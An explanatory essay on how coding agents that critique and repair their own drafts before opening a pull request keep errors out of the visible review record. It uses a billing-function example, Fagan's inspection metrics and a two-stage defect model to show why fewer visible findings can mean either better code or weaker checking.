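# What overseers can no longer see when coding agents review their own work before submitting it

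## How software teams come to see errors in a change

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Most software teams do this, usually alongside automated tests. Both are meant to catch mistakes, and both leave records such as comments, failed tests and corrected versions. Managers, auditors and researchers use these records as evidence of how good the code is and how carefully the team checked it.

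Coding agents now often write software changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model inside a loop, where it can read and write files, run commands and tests, look at the results, and try again until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. Examples are Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. An agent can also criticise, test and repair its own draft before anyone else sees it. Internal review is any critique, test or scan that runs before the agent submits its work and whose results go back to the agent. In external review, a person or a separate tool checks the change after submission, and the results go on its public record. When internal review catches an error, the team has no comment or failed test to read.

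### The life of a change

A change starts with a task, such as a bug report or a customer's request. The task is recorded in a ticket or, for an agent, a prompt. The people who read this record are mostly those who plan the work.

The author then drafts the change on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and saves the work in steps called commits. Human authors have always corrected themselves at this stage, and whatever they type and delete before a commit leaves no trace. An agent can leave a fuller record, because its session log stores its messages, the tools it called, what those tools returned and the edits it made. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, Copilot works in its own temporary environment, where it can run tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or badly styled code) before it sends its commits to the shared project. Since March 2026, each commit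 from the cloud version of the agent has carried a permanent link to the session log, for use in code review or a later audit, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Reviewers have to leave the review page to read the log.

That page is the pull request, a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase. It gathers what GitHub's *Pull requests* calls the context reviewers need: the author's description, the discussion, the list of commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which compares the old and new code line by line. An author can open a pull request as a draft, which nobody can merge. Marking the draft ready for review requests a review from the people responsible for that part of the code. Submission is the moment the agent presents its change for external review, usually by opening the pull request or marking a draft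 ready.

Automated checks are programs that build the submitted software, run its tests or scan it for security problems. A team can require a pass before merging. Authors are the first to read the failures, and reviewers often wait for a pass before they start. GitHub's *Status checks* shows two weaknesses in the resulting record. A skipped job still reports "Success", so a passing result does not always mean that a test ran. GitHub also archives check data after 400 days and deletes it ten days later, so an auditor looking two years later will find none there.

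A human reviewer reads the diff and then leaves a general comment, approves the change, or requests changes, the three options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Reviewers can also comment on particular lines, and the conversation stays in the pull request's timeline. If the reviewer requests changes, the author adds new commits and the checks run again. This exchange is the most detailed part of the record, and researchers studying what review accomplishes mostly count what they find in it.

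Merging joins the change to the main codebase. Deployment then puts the merged code on the machines that customers use. From then on, the traces are in deployment logs, incident reports and support tickets, which operations staff read more than reviewers do. If the change causes problems, the team may revert it, which means undoing the merge. On GitHub, a revert is a new pull request, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains, so it has its own description and discussion. Delivery metrics, which measure how fast changes reach production and how often they fail there, use data from these late steps.

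### Three errors in a billing function

Suppose a company sells monthly subscriptions and asks an agent to let customers switch plans mid-month and pay for each plan by the day. A customer who spends 15 days of a 30-day month on a $30 plan and 15 days on a $60 plan should pay $15 plus $30, or $45.

The agent's first complete draft has three errors. It counts the day of the switch under both plans, so this customer pays for 16 days of the cheaper plan and the bill comes to $46 (the day-count error). It also applies the current list price to customers on annual contracts, whose price the sales department has fixed for the year (the contract error). Finally, when the payment service is slow to respond, the function sends the charge again without checking whether the earlier attempt went through, so some customers pay twice (the retry error).

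Before submitting, the agent writes a test for the $45 case, gets $46, and fixes the day count. It opens a pull request and the automated checks pass. A reviewer who happens to know about the annual contracts asks for a change, the agent makes it, and the reviewer approves. Nobody notices the retry error, because no test simulates a slow payment service and the code reads well. Two weeks after deployment, the payment service slows down for an afternoon, customers complain of double charges, and the team reverts the change.

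| Error | Who finds it | Where the trace sits |
|---|---|---|
| Day-count | The agent, before submission | Session log |
| Contract | A human reviewer | Comment, request for changes and new commit on the pull request |
| Retry | Customers, after deployment | Support tickets and the pull request that reverts the change |

On the day of the merge, someone who reads only the pull request sees one error, which the team caught and fixed. The first draft had three errors, and the merged code has one, which the pull request doesn't show.

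### Findings are not defects

A defect is a fault in the code, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A finding is a report from a reviewer or a tool that something is wrong, and it may be mistaken. An escaped defect is one that remains in the code after both internal and external review. The billing change had three defects. It had two findings before the merge, only one of them on the pull request, and the retry error was an escaped defect.

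A review can produce more findings than there are defects, because a reviewer misreads the code, two tools flag the same fault, or a comment is about a variable's name rather than a fault. It can also produce fewer, because some defects go unnoticed.

Michael Fagan, the IBM engineer who turned code review into a formal procedure, dealt with the second problem in 1976. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, defined an inspection's error detection efficiency as the errors it finds divided by all the errors present before it began. This is a catch rate, the share of the defects present at a stage that the stage finds. If a review with a known catch rate *c* makes *F* correct findings, each about a different defect, an estimate of what remains is

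*F* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

In Fagan's example, the catch rate is 50 percent and ten errors are found, so about ten remain in the code. If the same ten were found at a catch rate of 80 percent, two or three would remain, and at 20 percent, forty would. The number of errors found is therefore a poor guide to the number remaining without the catch rate.

The share of errors a review catches is hard to measure at the time, because nobody yet knows the total. Fagan calculated this share afterwards for a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use turned up none. The inspections therefore caught 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand statements, or 82 percent. The 46 leaves out any error that nobody found, such as a fault in a rarely used branch, so 82 percent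 is best read as an upper limit.

How people review work also affects how many defects they find. NASA's *5.03*, the page on inspection reports in the agency's software engineering handbook, cites an analysis of more than 2,400 inspections in which teams of four to six people found an average of 12 defects, while teams of other sizes found 7. The comparison is rough, because large and small teams may have inspected different material. Still, a lower count from a smaller team does not by itself show that a document contains fewer defects.

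### How review records became evidence

Fagan came from hardware, where, he later recalled, a mistake in silicon meant scrapping the pieces, fixing the design and running the lot again, so nobody could overlook the cost of errors. He brought the same attitude to programs through inspection. A trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, led a small team through five steps: an overview, individual preparation, a meeting to find errors, rework, and a follow-up to check that the errors had been fixed. If rework touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. The moderator had one day to write a report classifying every error by type and severity, and a summary went to the managers in charge.

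Fagan's inspections were thorough and slow. For systems software, he budgeted 90 to 100 person-hours for one inspection with four people. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, recount how the procedure became less formal. In the 1990s Lawrence Votta found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, which weakened the case for meetings. Contributors to open-source projects such as Linux and Apache could not have met in person, so they posted changes to mailing lists, where volunteers replied by email. That worked, but it was hard to track a review's progress or reconstruct it later. Web-based tools addressed this in the 2000s. Google had an internal one in 2006, and GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request popular. Automated checks followed, and eventually test results appeared next to the reviewers' comments.

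When teams moved to pull requests, they dropped the moderator, the meeting and usually the classification of errors. They kept a dated, searchable record, which they produce just by doing the work. The record suited people who had never attended the review.

Managers had wanted such a record from the start. Fagan ranked modules by errors per thousand lines so that managers could decide which to test harder or rewrite. But he insisted that they must never use the results to appraise programmers. Programmers who are penalized for each recorded error have a motive to keep errors off the record.

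Organisations that build safety-critical systems collect more formal records of their reviews. NASA's recommended inspection report lists every defect with its type, counts major and minor ones separately, and states whether the material passed or needs another inspection. The agency treats the number of defects found as a key indicator of an inspection's benefit. However, it sees a persistently high number of major defects as a sign of poor material, and a list made up almost entirely of minor ones as a sign that reviewers may be looking at the wrong things. A high count can therefore indicate both a useful review and poor code, and NASA advises watching trends alongside team size, preparation time and document length. Most pull requests include no such information about the effort behind them.

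Auditors mainly check whether a review happened at all. The billing company would face this check under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a rulebook for businesses that handle card data. Custom software must go through code review before release, and assessors examine evidence of changes to confirm that it did. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result. The standard also accepts automated review, and its rule about a separate reviewer covers only manual reviews, so it is unclear whether an agent's review of its own code would count. If it did, the evidence would be in the session log.

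### What a clean pull request leaves open

Fagan wanted programmers to find and fix errors as close to their origin as possible, because late rework cost 10 to 100 times as much. An agent that repairs its draft within the session follows this advice about as closely as anyone could, but it does so without the moderator's report, which was how everyone else learned what had gone wrong.

Reviewers already have reason to be wary of agent code that looks finished. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent, and it warns that agent code can compile, pass every test and still be wrong. The retry error is an example. Monperrus is more pessimistic and argues that human review of agent code tends to become a rubber stamp, because the code looks right, the tests pass and people won't make the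 effort that real scrutiny takes. Monperrus would give the job to independent reviewing agents that file structured reports. These would at least give people something to read, whereas a critique inside the coding agent's own session is visible only to those who open the log.

If the agent's internal review in the billing example had also found the contract error, the pull request would show passing checks, no requests for changes and one approval. It would look the same if the agent had missed the contract error and the reviewer had approved without reading, but two defects would reach customers instead of one. When an agent has already reviewed its own code, a clean pull request therefore doesn't show whether the agent caught an error or both the agent and the reviewer missed it.

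## What happens when an agent reviews its own work before submitting

In internal review, an agent drafts code, a critic or a test finds problems, and the agent fixes them. This loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it and the agent submits the code. Google, GitHub and OpenAI have all built such loops into their coding tools since 2025. Most of what the loop produces goes into the session log, while the pull request contains the final version of the code.

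### The loop, step by step

The first complete draft is the earliest version that the agent treats as ready to check. In the billing example, it is the function with three errors. The session log stores the edits that produced it, and the pull request may also hold a copy, depending on when the agent commits its work. When GitHub launched the Copilot agent, it said that the agent regularly pushes commits to a draft pull request while it works (quoted in TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*). A patient reviewer could then find the version that charged $46 among the commits. In February 2026, however, GitHub described the agent as reviewing its changes before it opens the pull request. If the agent commits only after the repair, the faulty version never reaches the pull request.

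The critique produces findings or test results. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes one example, the critic that Google added to its agent Jules. The critic reads the finished patch and its description, then makes one overall judgement. It might report that a patch passes every test but fails on other inputs, or that a change compiles but silently drops a required field. It returns the patch to Jules with its objections and doesn't fix anything itself.

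The agent then repairs the code, or decides that a finding is mistaken and leaves the code alone. Suppose the agent in the billing example needs two attempts to fix the day count. One plan costs $1 a day and the other costs $2. The first repair drops the day of the switch from both plans, so the customer pays for 15 days at $1 and 14 days at $2, or $43. The second repair gives the correct total of $45. The session log has both edits, but the diff on the pull request shows only the final function, with no sign of the failed first repair.

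The $43 bill also shows why an agent should repeat its critique after a repair, since the repair can introduce a new error. Fagan's teams saved repeat inspections for larger rework, but it is practical for an agent to check again after every edit.

The agent needs a rule for when to stop revising. According to Korevec and colleagues, Jules's critic can keep raising objections until no further issues remain, but the retry error could survive any number of rounds if the critic never notices it. GitHub makes a weaker commitment, that its agent "attempts to resolve" problems before it requests a review, which leaves open what happens when the attempt fails. A builder can also cap the number of rounds or the cost. A reviewer would want to know whether the loop ended because the critic had no more objections or because the agent ran out of attempts, but the finished code looks the same in both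 cases.

When the agent submits its work, the pull request contains the diff, the commits and a description that the agent wrote. The project's official checks run later. By default, GitHub's automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run, according to GitHub's settings guide. The first official tests therefore usually run on code that the agent has already repaired.

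| Step | Output in the billing example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| First complete draft | A function that charges $46 | Session log, plus an early commit if the agent pushes unfinished work |
| Critique | A failed test | Session log |
| Repair | Two edits, the first of them wrong | Session log; the agent may mention the repair in its summary on the pull request |
| Repeated critique | Another failed test, then a pass | Session log |
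| Stopping | A decision that the work is ready | Session log if the agent states its reasons, otherwise nowhere |
| Submission | The final function and its description | Pull request |

### The same model rereads its work

The simplest critic is the model that wrote the code. It can reread a draft as part of its ordinary reasoning, which leaves no trace beyond whatever reasoning is logged. It can also run a separate review that has its own instructions.

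OpenAI's Codex can review its own work with the /review command. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the company's engineers run it before they push code to GitHub. The author and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they may share blind spots. The review doesn't change the code. *Four Surfaces, One Reviewer* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, says the review's findings appear as a separate turn in the session transcript.

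Codex can also review a pull request after submission. According to *Codex CLI Automatic Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026), a local review reports its findings in the transcript, while a cloud review posts them as comments beside the relevant lines of the pull request, as a human reviewer would. Suppose Codex notices that the billing function ignores annual contracts. If an engineer runs the review locally before pushing, the finding won't appear in the team's public record, whereas a cloud review after submission would show it to everyone with access to the pull request.

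OpenAI's published figures cover only the later reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that its cloud version wrote entirely by itself. They add that local reviews often catch issues before the code reaches GitHub, but they don't say how many.

Some suspicions may not reach even the transcript as findings. OpenAI trained its reviewer to avoid false alarms, at the price of missing some real errors, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. A finding is worth reporting when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, which Trębacz and colleagues express as

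*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *A*

where *P* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is the cost it would save, *V* is the cost of having a person check it, and *A* is the damage a false alarm does. Suppose the reviewer suspects the retry error. Catching it would save 40 hours of work, checking takes one hour, and a false alarm costs five hours' worth of trust. If the suspicion has a 10 percent chance of being right, the value is 4 − 1 − 4.5, or −1.5 hours, and the reviewer should not report it. At 20 percent the value is 8 − 1 − 4, or 3 hours, and it should. The reviewer doesn't literally work through this sum for every suspicion, but its training pushes it in this direction. A review with no findings can therefore follow from weak suspicions as well as from none.

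This balance suits a human reader. When the findings go back to an agent, checking a false alarm takes little effort, so a critic that flags more possible problems might make sense. OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the automated checks it uses to train its models, for a similar reason.

### A separate critic

Other products use a separate critic to review the agent's work. Google compares its Jules critic to a peer reviewer, though it doesn't specify whether the critic runs on a different model. The design borrows from reinforcement learning, where an "actor" proposes something and a "critic" evaluates it. In reinforcement learning the evaluation changes the models, but in Jules it changes only what the agent does next in the current task, so catching an error doesn't improve the agent's next first draft.

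When Google launched the Jules critic in August 2025, it told users that the code they received would already have been through internal review, but that they should still review it carefully. Three weeks later, Google let users watch the critic's step-by-step evaluation live in the Jules interface, according to its *Improved Jules Critic* (2025). This helps whoever is running the task, but a colleague who later opens the pull request on GitHub may not see the evaluation.

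Google then introduced criticism even earlier, at the planning stage. Jules makes a plan before it writes code, and users can let it proceed without approving the plan. Since January 2026, a second agent has criticised and refined those unapproved plans. This cut task failures by 9.5 percent, according to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026). If a planning critic had pointed out that annual customers have fixed prices, the contract error would never have entered the billing code. Even the first draft would have had two errors instead of three, and only the planning record would show why.

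Google is closing Jules and moving its capabilities into Antigravity, a newer development platform, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). Users can export their plans, full activity logs and patches, according to 24 Канал's *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску* (2026).

GitHub's Copilot agent uses a separate product, Copilot code review, for what GitHub calls a second opinion. In one session, the review found that the agent's way of joining pieces of text was too complicated, and the agent simplified the code before the pull request appeared. GitHub says such issues "used to be your problem." This one was a matter of style rather than a defect, but a human reviewer could easily have commented on it.

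### Tests and security scanners

Tests and scanners don't depend on a model's judgement. The Copilot agent automatically runs the project's tests and linter, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). A failure at this stage appears in the session log, not among the pull request's checks.

If the agent keeps the test it wrote for the $45 bill, that test is part of the diff, and a reviewer can see that the agent thought about mid-month switches. But the reviewer can't tell from the test how many times it failed before it passed.

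Since October 2025, Copilot has also run three security tools on its new code. CodeQL analyses the code for vulnerabilities, a second tool looks up newly added software packages in a database of known problems, and a third searches for secrets such as passwords and access keys. If a different draft of the billing function contained the key to the payment service, the third tool would flag it and the agent would remove it. If the key had reached the shared project, the team would probably have had to replace it, and several people would have heard about the mistake.

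The security tools came with the only feature that deliberately puts internal findings on the pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, the agent tries to fix what the scans and the code review find, then describes what it did in the pull request summary. A reviewer might read there that the agent removed an access key. GitHub's later announcements describe the same repairs without mentioning the summary, so it is unclear how consistently the agent still reports them. Even when it does, the agent is describing its own mistakes, and a sentence or two would leave out most of the detail.

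In June 2026 GitHub extended these scans to other companies' agents that work on its site, including Claude and Codex, and turned them on by default, according to its *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). The company credits the scans with preventing hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. That total covers all its customers, and a team couldn't work out its own share from its pull requests. According to OpenAI, Codex also has its own security scan, which can examine uncommitted changes and lets users either fix the findings or export them for tracking. Exporting a finding keeps it on record even when the fix comes before the commit.

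### The reviewer that works before and after submission

Copilot code review can examine the same change twice, once inside the agent's session and again on the pull request. The second review used to be limited when it started automatically on the Copilot agent's own work, but since August 2026 these pull requests can get the full version, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). The first review records its findings in the log, and the second posts comments. If the first review leads the agent to fix problems, Copilot will post fewer comments on agent-written changes, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how good the drafts were.

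Two changes in September 2026 expanded Copilot's role as a reviewer after submission. It now assesses in each review whether the pull request is ready to approve, and administrators can let it give the approval itself, though this option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). It also marks its own comments as resolved once a new commit addresses them (GitHub, *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review*, 2026). With these options on, Copilot could write a change, criticise and repair it, review it again and approve it. The findings from the first review would be in the log, and those from the second would be in resolved threads.

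### What leaves the pull request

Internal review takes six kinds of information off the pull request, or keeps them from getting there.

The first-draft error rate is the number of defects per change in the agent's first complete version. The billing draft had three defects, but the pull request shows only the contract error. A team can't tell from pull requests whether a new model writes better first drafts than the old one, because it sees both models' work only after repairs.

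Self-review also hides the types and locations of errors from overseers. The day-count error is a mistake about the boundary between two periods, which is easy to repeat elsewhere. Suppose agents make the same mistake in the code for refunds and free trials, and fix it each time within the session. The reviewer sees three clean pull requests and has no reason to suggest one shared function for counting days, as they probably would have after commenting on the same mistake three times.

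Some caught errors are near misses, which would have done serious harm. The day-count error would have cost each affected customer only a dollar. If internal review had caught the retry error instead, the agent would have narrowly avoided charging people twice, but the pull request would look just as routine.

The reviewer also can't see how many rounds of repair the agent went through. A long exchange between a human reviewer and an author suggests that the code is difficult. If the reviewer could see that the agent's figure went from $46 to $43 to $45, they would have a small hint that the date arithmetic deserves a closer look.

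Dismissed findings may be the most valuable of the six, because the code they concern is still there. Nobody noticed the retry error in the original example, but suppose a critic had warned about it and the agent had rejected the warning because it assumed that the payment service ignores duplicate charges. A reviewer who has worked with the payment service could correct that assumption, but only if they knew about it. Disagreements on the pull request are easier to see. According to GitHub, since August 2026 people who close a Copilot comment can choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason. GitHub presents these labels mainly as feedback for its product team, but choosing one at least requires somebody to look at the finding.

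Human reviewers learn by finding errors in a pull request, though the pull request never recorded everything they learned. The reviewer who caught the contract error had to remember how annual contracts work and trace where the function gets its prices. A colleague who read the reviewer's comment learned something too. If the agent had fixed the error first, both would have seen a correct price lookup and perhaps never thought about contracts. It is hard to judge how much reviewers learn this way. They could learn some of it from the log later, but only if they chose to read it.

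### Human authors also fix drafts in private

A human author might well have made the day-count error, noticed the $46 bill and fixed it before the first commit. The pull request would look just like the agent's, and there would usually be no log. By this comparison, agents have made the early stages of programming easier to observe.

The case is strongest for agents that run in the cloud, because overseers can see much more of what these agents do before a commit than most employers can see of their programmers' work. By default, anyone with access to a repository can see the Copilot cloud agent's sessions there, and users can archive those sessions but not delete them, according to GitHub. Some large customers can also collect the prompts, responses and tool calls from all their Copilot tools, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). GitHub's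 *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes how reviewers can ask Copilot's chat tool what the agent changed, what it validated and why, instead of reading a log.

Sessions on a programmer's own computer are closer to a traditional private draft. Copilot doesn't share them by default, and the user can delete them. Even a human's criticism can stay out of the pull request. OpenAI describes a review pane in the Codex app where a person can examine uncommitted changes and give the agent feedback. If the programmer catches the contract error there, the pull request has no comment showing that a human found it.

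Human authors have one advantage as a source of information because they remember their earlier work. A programmer who has fixed the same date mistake three times can warn a colleague or mention it when a reviewer asks. An agent starting a new task may have no access to what happened in the last one unless someone has saved the lesson where the agent will look.

Whether overseers lose information when an agent reviews its own work therefore depends on the comparison. A human author's pull request never showed the errors in the first draft either, so overseers lose little compared with that. They lose more compared with an agent that submits its first draft unreviewed, because the official checks and the reviewers are then the first to find the errors, and their findings go on the pull request. The day-count error would have appeared there as a failed check or a comment.

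Many teams may have both kinds of pull request in the same repository. The scans and code review that GitHub added to the Copilot agent in October 2025 required no configuration, so a team's agent could start repairing more of its drafts without anyone on the team deciding that it should. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to switch off individual tools. The number of review comments per agent-written change could therefore fall in one month and rise in another even if the agent's first drafts were no better or worse.

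## Why fewer visible errors can mean better code or weaker checking

In a simple model of internal and external review, the merged code can differ greatly while the number of findings on the pull requests stays the same.

### A model with two stages

Let *N* be the number of defects in the first drafts that a team's agents write in a month. Internal review removes a share *s* of them before submission, and external review finds a share *h* of the rest. The number of visible findings, *V*, and the number of escaped defects, *E*, are then

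*V* = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *h*

*E* = *N* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *h*)

For now, assume that every finding is correct, that no two findings concern the same defect, and that every repair works.

Suppose the agents' drafts contain 100 defects and the agents do no internal review. If external reviewers catch 60 percent, they find 60 defects and miss 40. The team then turns on internal review, which removes 70 defects before submission. If external reviewers still catch 60 percent, they find 18 of the remaining 30 defects and miss 12. The numbers of defects found and missed have both fallen by 70 percent, so in this case fewer findings reflect better code.

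But suppose internal review removes only 20 defects, and the reviewers have grown so used to changes that look finished that they now catch 22.5 percent of the 80 defects that reach them. They again find 18, but this time 62 escape, which is 22 more than before the team had internal review.

The team could also see 18 findings because it switched to a model that writes better first drafts, with no internal review at all.

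| Situation | Defects in first drafts | Removed internally | Visible findings | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal review | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Good internal review, careful reviewers | 100 | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Poor internal review, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| Better first drafts, no internal review | 30 | 0 | 18 | 12 |

A manager who has only the 18 findings can't tell the last three situations apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The manager has one number and three unknowns, and another year of the same counts wouldn't help.

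Customers get the same 12 escaped defects whether the agents wrote good drafts or repaired bad ones, so that part of the uncertainty does them no harm. The uncertainty that matters to them is about *h*. Dividing one equation by the other gives *E* = *V* × (1 − *h*) / *h*, which is Fagan's estimate again and doesn't depend on *N* or *s*.

*h* is hard to guess. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that inspections found between 8.5 and 92.7 percent of defects, with a median of 30 percent. With 18 visible findings, the median rate implies 42 escaped defects, the highest rate one or two, and the lowest 194. One team's reviews would probably vary much less than inspections from different companies and decades, but a team that has never measured its catch rate doesn't know where it falls in that range.

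### Telephone software where findings pointed both ways

Real projects show both patterns. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, compared three studies of telecommunications software. Each study examined whether modules with many faults before release also had many afterwards.

In Fenton and Ohlsson's original study, modules with no faults after release contained 93 percent of the faults that testers found before one release and 77 percent before the next, so a long list of findings was a good sign. In the first replication, those shares were only 36, 29 and 13 percent. In the second, which covered five releases of an Ericsson product, they ranged from 2 to 26 percent. Most of the early findings in these later projects were in modules that had further faults after release, so a long list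 was a bad sign.

The three studies counted later faults over different periods. The original included the first year of operation, while the second replication stopped at tests on the customer's site. But Galinac Grbac and colleagues point out that counting for longer could only have lowered their percentages, which would have widened the gap.

The two-stage model allows for both results. If testers examine all modules equally hard, those that arrive with more defects will have more findings and more escapes. But if all modules arrive equally defective and testers work harder on some, those will have more findings and fewer escapes. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a study by Wu and others that found contradictory patterns in two consecutive projects with the same developers and tools. Wu's team attributed the difference to how much effort each project had spent on review and testing.

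A Bell Labs paper, *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction*, proposes using the effort spent on an inspection to estimate what share of the errors it caught, but pull requests rarely record that effort.

### Easy defects and hard defects

In the earlier example, *h* fell because reviewers paid less attention. It can also fall when they pay as much attention as before, because internal review changes the mix of defects that reaches them.

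Suppose 80 of the 100 defects are easy to find, like the day-count error, which one simple test exposes. The other 20 are hard, like the retry error, which does no harm until the payment service slows down. External review finds 70 percent of the easy defects and 20 percent of the hard ones. Without internal review, it catches 56 easy and 4 hard defects, or 60 percent of the total, and 40 escape.

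Now the agents start to review their own work and remove 90 percent of the easy defects but only 10 percent of the hard ones. The figures below are averages, so they include fractions of a defect.

| Stage | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Left after internal review | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Found in external review | 5.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Escaped | 2.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 |

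External review now catches 9.2 of 26 defects, or about 35 percent. A manager who tracked this rate might conclude that the reviewers had become careless, even though they are as likely as ever to notice any given defect. A manager who still relied on last year's 60 percent would estimate that about 6 defects had escaped, when nearly 17 had.

The code has still improved, since the number of escaped defects has fallen from 40 to 16.8. But almost all of that drop is in easy defects, and the number of escaped hard ones has fallen only from 16 to 14.4. If a hard defect does ten times as much damage as an easy one, total damage falls by about a fifth, even though the number of escaped defects falls by more than half.

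Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. They gave each possible fault its own probability of getting past a particular check. If *a* is the average probability that the first check misses a fault, and *b* is the average for the second, then the probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

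*a* × *b* + covariance

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one check to catch also tend to be hard for the other. In the example, *a* is 0.26 and *b* is 0.40, so two unrelated checks would let through 10.4 percent of the defects. The covariance adds 6.4 percentage points, which gives the 16.8 percent in the table.

If a team repeats the same check, the second pass will on average catch a smaller share of the remaining faults than the first pass caught of the original ones, unless every fault is equally hard to find. A different kind of check can do better, and can even catch a larger share of the remaining faults than it would have caught of the original ones.

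Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs and asked computer science students to find them, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing the programs. On average, readers found 57 percent of the faults and testers found 52 percent. The published figures imply that a second reader would find only 43 percent of the faults the first had missed, while a tester would find 56 percent of them. Ninety-four percent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of the readers missed.

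The subjects were students and the faults were few, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Internal review by agents could likewise make external review either more or less effective. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example know the business well but skim the routine code, and find 80 percent of the hard defects and 30 percent of the easy ones. Without internal review, they catch 40 percent of all defects. Once the agents have removed most of the easy defects, the same reviewers catch 65 percent of what remains, and only about 9 defects escape. Researchers would have to measure how far agents and human reviewers miss the same kinds of defects in practice.

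### What a perfect session log would add

Suppose the team also has an accurate log of every defect that internal review removed. The number of defects in the log, *R* = *N* × *s*, distinguishes two of the situations that looked alike. *R* is 70 with good internal review and careful reviewers, and 20 with poor internal review and inattentive reviewers.

The log also shows that the first drafts contained at least *R* + *V* defects. This lower bound is 88 in the good case and 38 in the bad case, although both sets of drafts contained 100 defects. The bound is looser when checking is weaker. A manager who mistook it for the total would think that the agents in the bad case had written much better drafts and that internal review had caught 53 percent of their defects (20 of 38), when it had caught 20 percent (20 of 100).

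Even with a perfect log, *E* is unknown. The 20 fixes in the log and the 18 findings in the pull requests fit the case above, where the drafts had 100 defects and 62 escaped. They also fit a case where the drafts had only 50 defects, internal review removed 20, careful reviewers found 18 of the remaining 30, and 12 escaped. Customers would encounter about five times as many defects in the first case as in the second.

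Warnings that the agent dismissed might point to some of the escaped defects, but someone would have to check which warnings were right. The log would also contain nothing about defects that no one suspected.

False findings can also make the lower bound too high. Suppose an agent changes its code in response to 70 findings from its critic, but only 40 of them concern real defects. Reviewers find another 18 defects, and 12 escape. The first drafts therefore had 70 defects (40 + 18 + 12), but adding the 70 findings in the log to the 18 in the pull requests gives a lower bound of 88.

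Human inspectors also report many problems that are never corrected. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) describes a case in which inspectors found 236 problems in a software tool, and the tool's developer decided that 189 needed correcting. Some of the other 47, about a fifth of the total, may have been real but too trivial to fix. Still, if a fifth of the 88 findings in the log example were false, the bound would drop to about 70.

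Faulty repairs can also inflate the defect count. In the billing example, the agent's first repair of the day count was wrong and caused a second failed test, so anyone counting failed tests would conclude that the draft had two such defects when it had one.

### Reviews that authors had prepared for

The same ambiguity came up among human programmers in 2006. SmartBear, which sells code review software, had followed a group at Cisco that made MeetingPlace, a conferencing product. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents used SmartBear's tool to review every change before it entered the shared codebase. CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, written by SmartBear itself, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code.

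In about 15 percent of the reviews, the author had written notes on the change for the reviewers before the review began, which SmartBear called author preparation. SmartBear hadn't planned to study the practice, but it found "barely any defects" in the reviews with notes.

The detailed figures come from SmartBear's book on the study, which Conley discusses sceptically in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The researchers didn't fully trust the defects that developers had logged in the tool, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review as a defect, including changes of style. They found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61 percent of the reviews, and the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 130 per thousand lines. Reviews with author preparation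 never had more than 30 per thousand lines, and most often had none.

Most reviews of any kind found no defects, so the ceiling of 30 is the striking result. If prepared reviews had followed the general pattern, only about one in six of those with any defects would have fallen below 30, so chance is unlikely to explain why they all did.

Conley (2010) quotes the two explanations that Jason Cohen gives in the book. Authors who have to explain their changes think them through again and may fix most of the defects before anyone else looks. Alternatively, the notes may have a "blinding effect" on reviewers, who check that the code does what the author says and don't ask whether it should. In terms of the model, *s* went up in the first case and *h* went down in the second. Both changes reduce visible findings, but the first reduces escapes and the second increases them.

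SmartBear tried to settle the question by reading a random sample of 300 prepared reviews. According to CMCrossroads, reviewers in many cases argued with the author's notes or thought about the consequences for other parts of the code. SmartBear concluded that the authors had fixed the errors themselves and recommended preparation to everyone.

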